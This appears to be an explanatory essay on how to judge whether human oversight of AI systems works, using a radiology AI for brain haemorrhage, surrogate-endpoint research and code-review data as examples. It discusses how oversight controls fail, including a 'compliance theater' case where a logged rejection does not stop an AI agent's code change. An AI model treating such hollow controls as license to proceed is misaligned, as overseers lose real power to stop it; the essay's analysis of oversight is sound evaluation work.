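# Proxy metrics for evaluating whether human oversight of AI systems works

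## What human oversight is for and what it means for it to work

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned task of monitoring the system and intervening when its outputs or actions would cause harm. Hospitals, welfare offices, insurers and employers give people this task, and the law increasingly requires them to, most prominently in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It is hard to tell from outside whether these people prevent any harm, so organisations tend to point to facts that are easier to record, such as that staff use the tool, that they like it, or that someone approved every output. How useful these records are depends on what oversight is for.

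One example of human oversight is a radiologist who signs off an AI tool's readings of head CT scans from patients who may be bleeding inside the skull. The tool's output is a flag for suspected haemorrhage on the radiologist's worklist, a probability score, a coloured overlay on the suspect region, and perhaps a draft report. The radiologist looks at the scan, decides whether the tool is right, and signs the report that the stroke team or neurosurgeons will act on. She is the reviewer, the person whose task is to oversee the system. She intervenes if she strikes the finding from the draft, asks a colleague for a second opinion, or switches off the tool's display.

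Tools of this kind miss some haemorrhages and flag others that aren't there. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, the software flagged bleeding on 101 emergency scans that showed none. The causes of these false alarms included thickened membranes, calcium deposits, blood vessels and image artefacts. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study across several centres, the AI missed 45 haemorrhages, all of which radiologists diagnosed. It also wrongly flagged 12.65% of the scans without a haemorrhage, compared with 0.17% for radiologists.

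The head-scan case is one of four on which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tries out a general framework for oversight. The framework came out of a week-long seminar in summer 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists tried to agree on what oversight is. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), records that one working group described oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation. It deals with the risk that remains after testing, documentation and the other safeguards.

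The radiologist need not be the only overseer. A senior colleague may audit her reports, a safety officer may watch for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy, and a compliance officer may check that the hospital uses it as the regulator approved. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Only the real-time reviewer can catch an error before it harms the current patient.

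### Approving each output, or watching with the power to stop

Many people know oversight as "human in the loop", a phrase writers use loosely. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a typical definition that asks only for human input "at some level", and dismisses it as too vague to mean anything in practice. The phrase is used loosely partly because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to aviation, where the person in the loop prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's feedback helps train the model. Someone who labels images is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but may have no way to stop anything the system does.

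In its narrower and more useful sense, human-in-the-loop means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect, as when a radiologist must sign every report before it leaves the department. The usual alternative is to have a person "on the loop", where the system acts by default and someone monitors it with the power to step in. For example, a tool might move suspected bleeds to the top of the worklist by itself while a senior radiologist watches and can suspend it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs. Approving every output gives the strongest control but is slow, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp when there are many outputs. Monitoring keeps the speed but depends on the person staying vigilant, and vigilance fades. Approving each action is not possible for AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

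*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, who think that a human in the loop differs in kind from a human on the loop. The person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process yields no output without her contribution. The person on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process would run without her, but she can prevent, modify or override its output. Baum and Laux count oversight proper as corrective. This distinction is useful even for a radiologist who must sign every report. The signature requirement makes her part of the process that produces reports, but she oversees the AI only insofar as she would refuse to sign a wrong one. If she signs whatever arrives, she is in the loop but is not overseeing the AI.

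### What counts as working

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms arising from the system operations". The natural baseline is the same system running without the reviewer, so oversight is effective if adding the reviewer makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS says oversight should have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes and warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful ones.

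The definition is about harm, so a reviewer can make many corrections and still fail to meet it. A radiologist who fixes fifty clumsy phrases in draft reports but doesn't catch that one of them missed a bleed has left a patient in danger.

A reviewer can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank by how much they demand of the reviewer. Handover demands the least. The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the images never reach the AI server and the radiologist reads the scan unaided. Error detection is harder because the tool gives no sign that anything is wrong. The radiologist has to notice that the bright spot it flagged is a calcium deposit, and then decide to override it. The third way, which they call synergy, is the hardest. The reviewer has to reject the wrong outputs and trust the right ones so reliably that the person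 and AI together do better than either would alone.

The multicentre study *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* gives an idea of how much synergy could improve detection of haemorrhages on head scans. The AI detected all 12 haemorrhages that radiologists missed, and radiologists found all 45 that the AI missed. From these misses, the study reports a potential sensitivity (the share of real haemorrhages found) of 99.7 to 100% for a perfect combination of the two, compared with 98.91% for radiologists and 95.91% for the AI. To reach that ceiling, someone would have to know which of the two to believe each time they disagree, and the AI wrongly flags about one clean scan in eight.

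*Humanwashing* cites a review of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together tended to perform significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Oversight only has to improve on the AI without its reviewer, so this finding doesn't prove that oversight fails. A radiologist working with an AI tool may do worse than she would by herself and still harm far fewer patients than the tool would unsupervised. The finding does rule out the assumption that a person and a machine will complement each other just because their strengths differ.

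### Four conditions, and how oversight fails without them

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer can mitigate a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the system or its effects. Suppose the software pages the stroke team as soon as it flags a scan, and treatment has begun by the time the radiologist rejects the flag. Her rejection changes nothing. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. Something similar happened in 2020, when Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but EDPS notes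 that the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, even if imperfectly, to identify the risk and the action that would avert it. The radiologist lacks it if she sees the draft report without the images. She may also lack it with the images, if nobody has told her that the tool does poorly on patients who have recently had brain surgery.

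A reviewer has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. At the end of a night shift, a radiologist may have full authority and every relevant fact on her screen but be too exhausted to use either. A lack of self-control need not be the reviewer's fault. Sterz and colleagues describe a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's attention would wander, and they count that oversight as ineffective.

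She also has to want to reduce the risk, which is what they mean by fitting intentions. Malice is the extreme case of lacking them, but a reviewer can lack them without being malicious. If the hospital rewards the radiologist for the number of reports she finishes, agreeing with the tool is the quickest way to finish more. A reviewer who must justify each override in writing, and doubts that her justification will satisfy anyone, may stop overriding.

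Sterz and colleagues define a reviewer as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions to a degree that suits the context. The 2026 framework, which shares some authors with the earlier paper, judges effectiveness by whether harm went down. The two standards can give different results. For example, a radiologist may have the authority and training she needs, be well rested and well intentioned, and still miss a bleed three millimetres thick that the tool also missed. One could defend the older definition by replying that she lacked epistemic access because she did not know about the bleed. But then no training certificate or well-designed screen can establish epistemic access. That requires testing whether she notices such bleeds, which is a test of the oversight itself.

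So the conditions, in any form that an organisation can check beforehand, enable oversight but do not prove that it works. According to Langer and colleagues, the Dagstuhl working group on definitions, which included Sterz, also held that training, design and organisational conditions are necessary enablers of oversight but not oversight itself, and that oversight is effective only when the risks are sufficiently reduced.

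### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Even a capable and willing reviewer may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without adequately checking it. Overreliance is the acceptance of AI outputs that are wrong. Automation bias does damage when it leads the reviewer to accept a wrong output. While the tool is right, the bias does no visible damage, and a radiologist who accepted a hundred correct flags without checking them looks the same in the records as one who checked them all.

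When a system rarely errs, it is rational for reviewers to put their attention elsewhere, as Sterz and colleagues point out, so laziness is a poor explanation for their inattention. A long spell without bad consequences can also lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey named "learned carelessness". Reviewers may therefore check a more reliable tool less carefully. Expertise offers limited protection. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among experienced readers as well as novices. On head scans, a missing flag can mislead reviewers as badly as a false one, because they find its absence reassuring.

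The opposite failure, rejecting correct outputs, gets less attention. It happens when people distrust a system or overrate their own judgement, and review then adds harm that the AI alone would not have caused. Sterz and colleagues mention reviewers in badly designed jobs who overwrite outputs in order to feel needed. The cause can also be more innocent. After seeing enough flags on clean scans, a radiologist may start to dismiss flags, including some that are correct. The 12 haemorrhages that radiologists missed and the AI detected could be examples of this. The study describes its radiologists as AI-assisted, and any of them who could see the flag and still reported a clean scan rejected a correct output.

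To describe a reviewer's performance, we therefore need both her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs she identifies as wrong, and her false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs she wrongly rejects. A radiologist who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

### Four things one can observe

An evaluator can assess whether oversight works in the radiology department by looking at four things, each closer than the last to the harm that oversight is meant to prevent.

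| What one can observe | In the radiology department | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer exists | The rota names a radiologist for every scan that the AI reads | Whether she can do anything about a wrong output |
| The enabling conditions hold | She sees the images, can override the tool, knows its weak spots and has time to look | Whether she notices wrong outputs |
| What the reviewer does | She rejects a flag on a calcium deposit, or signs it | Whether patients fare better for it |
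| What changes as a result | Fewer missed bleeds and fewer needless treatments than without her | Whether the gain will survive a new version of the tool |

Most oversight paperwork belongs in the upper half of the table. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of what a compliance checklist might contain: the reviewer has had training, she has been told about automation bias, and there is a stop button. An auditor can check these in an afternoon. As an alternative, they describe a test that measures whether reviewers monitoring the system for a set time detect the erroneous outputs and override them correctly. This test requires experts in empirical research and may need repeating after every update.

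The easy observations are still useful because a bad result is decisive. A hospital without a reviewer has no oversight, and if the reviewer cannot change the report, the oversight doesn't work. A good result is much weaker evidence. Even a record of what the reviewer does is hard to interpret by itself. Overriding a flag on a head scan is a success if the flag was wrong and a mistake if the patient was bleeding, and we need the correct answer for that scan to tell which it was.

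## When an indirect measure counts as evidence

The correct answer for a head scan may take days to emerge, and in some fields the correct answer never emerges. A staff survey, login count, signature or time stamp becomes a proxy measure when someone uses it to judge indirectly whether oversight works. Some proxy measures are good evidence and others are nearly worthless, depending on how often the same result would appear when oversight fails.

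### Weighing an observation

To weigh an observation, we ask how probable it would be if oversight worked and how probable it would be if oversight didn't work. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio near 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

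Odds of 1 to 1 (even odds) are a probability of 50%, and odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%.

Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether a radiology department's oversight of its AI tool works, so she gives it a 50% chance of working. The figures in the next three examples are invented. She first learns from a survey that the radiologists are highly satisfied with the tool. People tend to like a tool that is quick and usually right, whether or not they catch its mistakes, so she puts the chance of this result at 85% if oversight works and 80% if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is about 1.06, which raises the probability that oversight works to about 52%.

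Suppose that, instead of reading the survey, she runs a seeded-error test, hiding known errors among the tool's outputs and counting how many the radiologists catch. A department with effective oversight has a 90% chance of passing, and a department without it has a 10% chance. A pass is nine times as likely if oversight is effective, so it raises her probability that the department's oversight works from 50% to 90%.

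In the third example, she checks the system's log and finds that radiologists approved long patient files two seconds after opening them. She would expect this in 1% of departments where oversight works and 30% of those where it doesn't. The ratio is 1/30, so the probability that oversight works falls to about 3%.

She also learns something if she looks for one of these things and doesn't find it, as the last column shows.

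| Observation (invented figures) | Chance if oversight works | Chance if it doesn't | Probability that oversight works, if she finds it | The same, if she doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High satisfaction | 85% | 80% | 52% | 43% |
| A passed seeded-error test | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Two-second approvals of long files | 1% | 30% | 3% | 59% |

Some proxies, such as the log, can show that oversight is ineffective but can't confirm that it works. If the log shows long files approved in two seconds, oversight is almost certainly ineffective, because nobody can read a long file that fast. If it shows no such approvals, the probability that oversight is effective rises only to 59%, because most departments with ineffective oversight don't have them either.

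*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, gives another indicator of this kind: an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. An evaluator needs enough cases to draw that conclusion. If a tool is wrong in 5% of its outputs, a reviewer who has seen 20 has a 36% chance of having met no errors, but after 200 the chance is below 1 in 20,000. Frequent overrides wouldn't show that the reviewer is doing the job well either, since some may be mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates alongside reviews of individual cases.

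Combining weak proxies adds only modest evidence. Ten indicators as weak as the satisfaction survey would together raise the evaluator's confidence from 50% to about 65%, and only if they were independent of one another, which they rarely are. Staff who like a tool also use it more and speak well of its explanations, so three good results may be little stronger as evidence than one.

Evaluators seldom have measured figures to put into the formula. The formula is still useful because it requires an estimate of how often the good result appears where oversight fails, which organisations tend to leave out when they present a proxy. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, publish figures on how AI agents do research and development inside the two companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks in these figures for evidence that staff understand the code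 the agents write, and concludes that the rate of human intervention comes closest. But an engineer may intervene because she read the code and saw a flaw, or only because the program crashed. Interventions would be common whether or not staff understood the code, so their rate is weak evidence of understanding.

### Why a good value is not enough

The general case against relying on proxies has two premises and a conclusion:

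1. Oversight is effective only if the reviewer makes harm less likely or less severe than it would be without her.
2. A proxy measure can take the same value where the reviewer makes this difference and where she makes none.
3. So the value of a proxy measure does not, by itself, establish that oversight is effective.

The first premise is the definition of effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues add that the harm includes any that human intervention introduces, so a reviewer's own mistakes make oversight less effective. Effectiveness is therefore the difference between the situation with the reviewer and the situation without her. A satisfaction score or a count of approvals describes only the situation with her.

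Whether the second premise holds depends on the proxy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "compliance theater" for a control that looks the way the policy describes but does nothing to reduce the risk. In its example, a review step records that a reviewer rejected an AI agent's change, but nothing connects the record to the step that runs the code, so the change goes ahead anyway. The log contains the same rejections as it would if each had blocked a faulty change.

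Under this conclusion, a proxy can still be strong evidence when we also know how it relates to effectiveness. Defenders of proxies will say that we often do know this. For example, departments whose staff are well trained, satisfied and unhurried may catch more errors than others. If the correlation is strong enough, defenders will argue, we don't need a more direct measure.

### What it takes to validate a proxy

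Medical researchers have argued over this question for decades, because drug trials also depend on proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, define a surrogate endpoint as a biomarker or intermediate outcome intended to substitute for a clinical endpoint, meaning how a patient feels, functions or survives. A blood test takes minutes, so using one as a surrogate can save a trial years of waiting for deaths. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* lists blood pressure as a well-established marker in cardiovascular disease. It also cites an analysis of 626 trials in which 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

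The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known warning against relying on an indirect measure. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. The investigators tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomised only the 1,727 whose arrhythmia a drug had suppressed. By the indirect measure, treatment had therefore worked in every randomised patient. But over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* cautions that doctors have since applied this result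 too broadly, to patients unlike those in the trial, but it was decisive for patients who had recently had a heart attack.

Extra heartbeats did correlate with death, and the drugs did suppress them. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate, and improvement in the surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They describe three ways it can arise, and each could happen to a measure of oversight.

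The treatment may also affect the outcome in a way that bypasses the proxy. For example, a hospital might simplify the radiologists' screen, which makes them more satisfied and perhaps more attentive but also hides the image slices that show the tool's errors.

The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause. Radiologists in a well-staffed department have more time, so they are happier and catch more errors. Satisfaction and catch rate then correlate across departments, but raising satisfaction with better coffee would not raise the catch rate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the same pattern in patients. Those at low risk do well on both the surrogate and survival, so the two correlate even if a treatment's effects on them are unrelated.

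Finally, the treatment may affect people differently. A training course might lead careful radiologists to spend longer on each scan while making their hurried colleagues more trusting of the tool. Average review time would rise, but the number of missed bleeds could rise too.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard that would rule such cases out. A valid surrogate, on his definition, is one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. As Weir and Taylor set out his criteria, the surrogate must predict the outcome, any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must bring an effect on the outcome, and the surrogate must capture everything that the treatment does to the outcome. Prentice wrote the last criterion in terms of the rate at which patients reach the outcome over time. In simplified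 form it is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve our prediction of her outcome. The suppression of extra heartbeats failed this criterion in CAST. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing those beats, they should have saved lives. They did not, so they must also have acted on the heart in some other way.

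Satisfaction fails the criterion just as clearly as a measure of oversight. Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists a course on recognising the kinds of bleed that the tool misses. The criterion requires two equally satisfied radiologists to have the same expected catch rate, even if only one of them took the course. But the course is meant to raise the catch rate, whatever its effect on satisfaction.

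Few proxies of any kind could meet Prentice's main requirement, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A more practical approach, which Weir and Taylor trace through the later literature, is to pool many trials and check separately whether patients with a better surrogate value also fare better, and whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. Using the surrogate to judge a new treatment requires good evidence of the second relationship.

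*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this to AI products. To evaluate a change to a product, a company can score the new version on a set of test tasks, or it can run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random half of users and compares the results. Scoring is much cheaper, so a company may want to use it as a surrogate for the A/B test. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criteria can hold in every experiment while the change in test score gives no information about whether users will benefit. The criteria can also fail when the change in score does give that information. He then examined 183 experiments from an archive of tests by the media site Upworthy and found only a weak relationship between the change in the surrogate score and the change in the real outcome, although both measurements were precise. Under his decision rule, the score alone was not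 enough to decide in any case.

This doesn't show that proxies for oversight are equally weak, and a poor correlation in the records can also make a proxy look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's made-up example, the true effects on the test score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users, but random noise in both measurements cuts the apparent figure to 24%. His work does show what kind of data a defender of proxies needs. Suppose twenty hospitals each changed how their radiologists review AI outputs. If the hospitals where review time rose most also saw the largest rise in catch rates, review time might serve as evidence in a twenty-first hospital that makes a similar change. But someone has to measure catch rates in the first twenty, so a proxy can replace direct evidence only after other people have collected it.

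### When the proxy becomes a target

Even a validated proxy can stop working once people know that it counts. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks in several countries had adopted monetary measures as targets, and that in most cases the relationship between the measure and inflation then broke down. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

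The likelihood ratio explains why. Suppose the hospital announces that it will treat two-second approvals as a failure of oversight. Radiologists who sign without reading can now open a file, answer an email and sign a minute later. In the invented figures above, the chance of a clean log was 99% where oversight works and 70% where it doesn't. After the announcement, both might be 99%, and a clean log would no longer be evidence that oversight works. Any two-second approvals that still appear would be as strong evidence of failure as before.

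El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. When extreme differences are common enough, maximizing the measure can mainly select cases where it is high for the wrong reason. Leaving files open resembles the weak form, since it wastes time and protects nobody. A quota for overrides would be more like the strong form, because a radiologist who must reject one output in twenty and can't find enough wrong ones will start rejecting correct ones.

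A slower problem arises when an organisation trusts a proxy so much that it stops checking outcomes. Schultzberg points out that a company which decides on test scores alone no longer learns how users fared, so the scores can stop tracking real benefit without anyone noticing. He proposes sending a random share of these decisions to a full experiment anyway. A radiology department could similarly send a random sample of signed reports to a second reader, even when every indicator looks good. The sample has to be random because rechecking only the suspicious reports would reveal nothing about the others.

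### When direct evidence is out of reach

Some organisations can reasonably object that proxies are the best measures they have. An employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Severe harms may be so rare that no single hospital sees enough of them to compare. Adding a fake haemorrhage case to a busy emergency department's workload as a test could delay the treatment of a real one.

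All of this may be true, and it affects what we can fairly demand of an organisation, but it doesn't make the proxy more informative. A satisfaction survey with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 has the same ratio even when it is the only evidence available, so in that case we should conclude that nobody knows whether oversight works.

Some direct measurement is often still possible, however. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, suggests that where correct answers are late or expensive, organisations can obtain them for a sample of cases, or estimate some quantities from signals such as how often reviewers disagree with the AI or escalate a case. Only the sample gives direct evidence, but checking a few hundred well-chosen cases may be affordable where a full check is not. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way of qualifying AI agents for use in companies, treats the success rate of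 human review as something to measure or, failing that, to state as an explicit assumption. This is a good rule because a regulator can challenge a stated assumption, such as a hospital's "we assume that our radiologists catch 70% of the tool's errors". A hospital that writes only "a radiologist reviews every report" leaves the same assumption unstated.

Medicine also offers a model for accepting a proxy provisionally. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in further trials. Weir and Taylor recommend wider use of such conditional approvals. Similarly, a hospital might start using an AI tool based on its reviewers' training records and a well-designed screen, on condition that it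 tests the reviewers within six months.

The record of accelerated approval suggests that the condition needs enforcing. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, nearly half of the drug uses that the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials and found a significant change in overall survival in only 34, so the surrogate had not settled whether patients would live longer. The other drugs may still have been useful, since some trials are too small to detect a difference in survival and patients can benefit in other ways. On a European scale of clinical benefit, 46 of the 98 trials that could be scored were in the top category.

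### What clinical studies measure

Most research on AI-assisted decisions in medicine has not measured whether clinicians catch wrong advice. For *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles and included 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. They sorted the studies' measures into three groups.

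| What the study measured | Studies, out of 45 | Most common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with the AI | 33 (73%) | Accuracy |
| Attitudes to the AI | 20 (44%) | Trust |
| Actions, such as accepting its advice | 18 (40%) | Agreement with the AI |
| All three | 5 (11%) | |

Only 2 of the 45 studies in the review measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI when its advice was wrong, which is the closest measure there to a catch rate. But 13 studies split their results by whether the advice was right or wrong, so the literature has more information about wrong advice than those 2 provide. The 13 studies often found that wrong advice lowered diagnostic performance. Small experiments that measured overreliance may also exist outside the review, because Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 articles for having too few participants.

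Most of the studies measured performance, which is much closer to the goal than trust is. Whether performance is evidence about oversight depends on the comparison. If clinicians diagnose better with the AI than without it, the AI is helping them. To find out whether clinicians improve on the AI's diagnoses, we need the AI's accuracy on the same cases without a clinician. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend measuring clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together. They also found that only 2 studies took place in real clinical settings, 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, and only 1 followed how decisions changed over time. A good catch rate measured outside real clinical settings would still need checking on a ward, where the reviewer is busier and knows the tool better.

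Lee argues that the usual measures do not reliably indicate what they are supposed to. An accurate model can still do harm if it leads clinicians to abandon correct judgements, and its accuracy score does not measure that harm. Trust is a poor guide to reliance, because people may report low trust but follow the AI anyway when they are short of time, or report high trust but ignore it in the cases that matter. Someone who performs well in a short trial may be copying the AI's answers, which leaves her unprepared when it fails. Lee draws these points from other researchers' experiments, and he offers his own set of measures as a starting point that still needs validation in each field.

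Three measures of reliance come from records of what the AI advised, what the reviewer decided and what the correct answer was. "Accept-on-wrong" is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. If she rejects every output she identifies as wrong, it equals 100% minus the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs she identifies. "Reject-on-correct" is the false-alarm rate, or the share of correct outputs she rejects. The "reliance slope" is her acceptance rate for correct outputs minus her acceptance rate for wrong ones, which equals the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. The slope is zero for a reviewer who accepts everything or rejects outputs at random.

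The comparison with the AI alone matters even when these figures look good, as an invented example shows. A tool reads 100 head scans for bleeding and gets 90 right. The radiologist rejects 8 of its 10 wrong readings and 9 of its 90 correct ones. Her catch rate is 80%, her false-alarm rate is 10% and her reliance slope is 70 percentage points. Yet each correct reading she rejects becomes a wrong report, so 89 of the final reports are right, one fewer than if the hospital had sent out the tool's readings unreviewed. Her review may still have prevented serious harm and left patients better off, for example if the 8 errors she caught were missed bleeds and the 9 she introduced led only to an unnecessary second scan.

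## User adoption, satisfaction and trust

Few organisations know their reviewers' catch rate, but most know how many staff use an AI tool and whether those staff like it. Adoption is how much people use a system, and satisfaction is how they judge the experience of using it. Trust is an expectation about the system. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) defines it, following research on automation, as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Any of the three can be high while another is low. A radiologist may use a tool every day because the hospital requires it, dislike its slow screen, and still expect its flags to be right.

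### What the measures were designed to predict

Adoption figures usually come from logs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a programmer as an AI user in any month in which the logs show at least one accepted line from the coding tool Cursor, or any lines or spending in Claude Code, another coding tool. This definition suits the paper's purpose of estimating how AI affects output, but it does not distinguish a programmer who accepted one line without reading it from one who checked a thousand.

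Questionnaires measure satisfaction and trust, typically by having people rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of Pyae's statements is "I generally trust the chatbot's answers".

The technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, predicts that people will use a system if they expect it to improve their work (perceived usefulness) and to take little effort (perceived ease of use). Predicting use matters because an organisation can spend a lot of money on software that nobody uses. But a screen that lets a radiologist sign forty draft reports with one click would score well on both measures while making her a worse reviewer.

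These measures are common even where mistakes can kill people. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on how people work with AI in such industries and found that researchers mostly measured users' perceptions, trust and attitudes. Emergency medicine looks somewhat better. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found that 4 of 20 studies relied on perceptions or similar user-centred methods, while 8 evaluated the tool live or prospectively.

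Saleem and colleagues also found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with integration into the patient record, fit with the workflow and the involvement of clinicians than with the algorithm's performance alone. So high adoption is weak evidence even that a tool is accurate, and whether reviewers catch its errors is a separate question.

### How each can be high while oversight fails

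Employers may require staff to use AI tools. He et al. mention that the e-commerce company Shopify called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Where people could lose their jobs for not using a tool, high usage mainly shows that they want to keep their jobs.

Approving without checking is also quick and pleasant. Checking a draft report against the scan takes effort, and most of the time it only confirms that the draft was right. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, cite evidence that people prefer less demanding thinking, as they do with other kinds of work, even in medical diagnosis. A reviewer may therefore enjoy working with the tool more after she stops checking its drafts.

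Reviewers rarely learn which errors they missed. A radiologist who signs a report that overlooks a bleed finds out only if the patient returns and someone tells her. Suppose a tool misses ten bleeds in each of two radiologists' caseloads, and one radiologist catches eight of them while the other catches one. The second radiologist is the worse reviewer, but she has more reason to give the tool a high score on a trust survey because she has seen it fail only once.

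People also like accurate tools, and an accurate tool leaves fewer errors to miss, so high satisfaction is not a bad sign in general.

### Adoption and review at a software company

He and colleagues tracked both AI adoption and code review at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged, or put into effect.

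The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

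Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. If people still reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

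Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. So the data don't suggest that people checked AI-written code less carefully than each other's. The volume of pull requests overwhelmed reviewers, and this affected the review of all code.

Data from other organisations also suggest that review depends on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. The contributors who automate the most, which the paper calls "fleet operators", had a review rate below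 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so automation can't fully explain why it is low. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

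A manager at the company could reply that nothing broke. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell a little.

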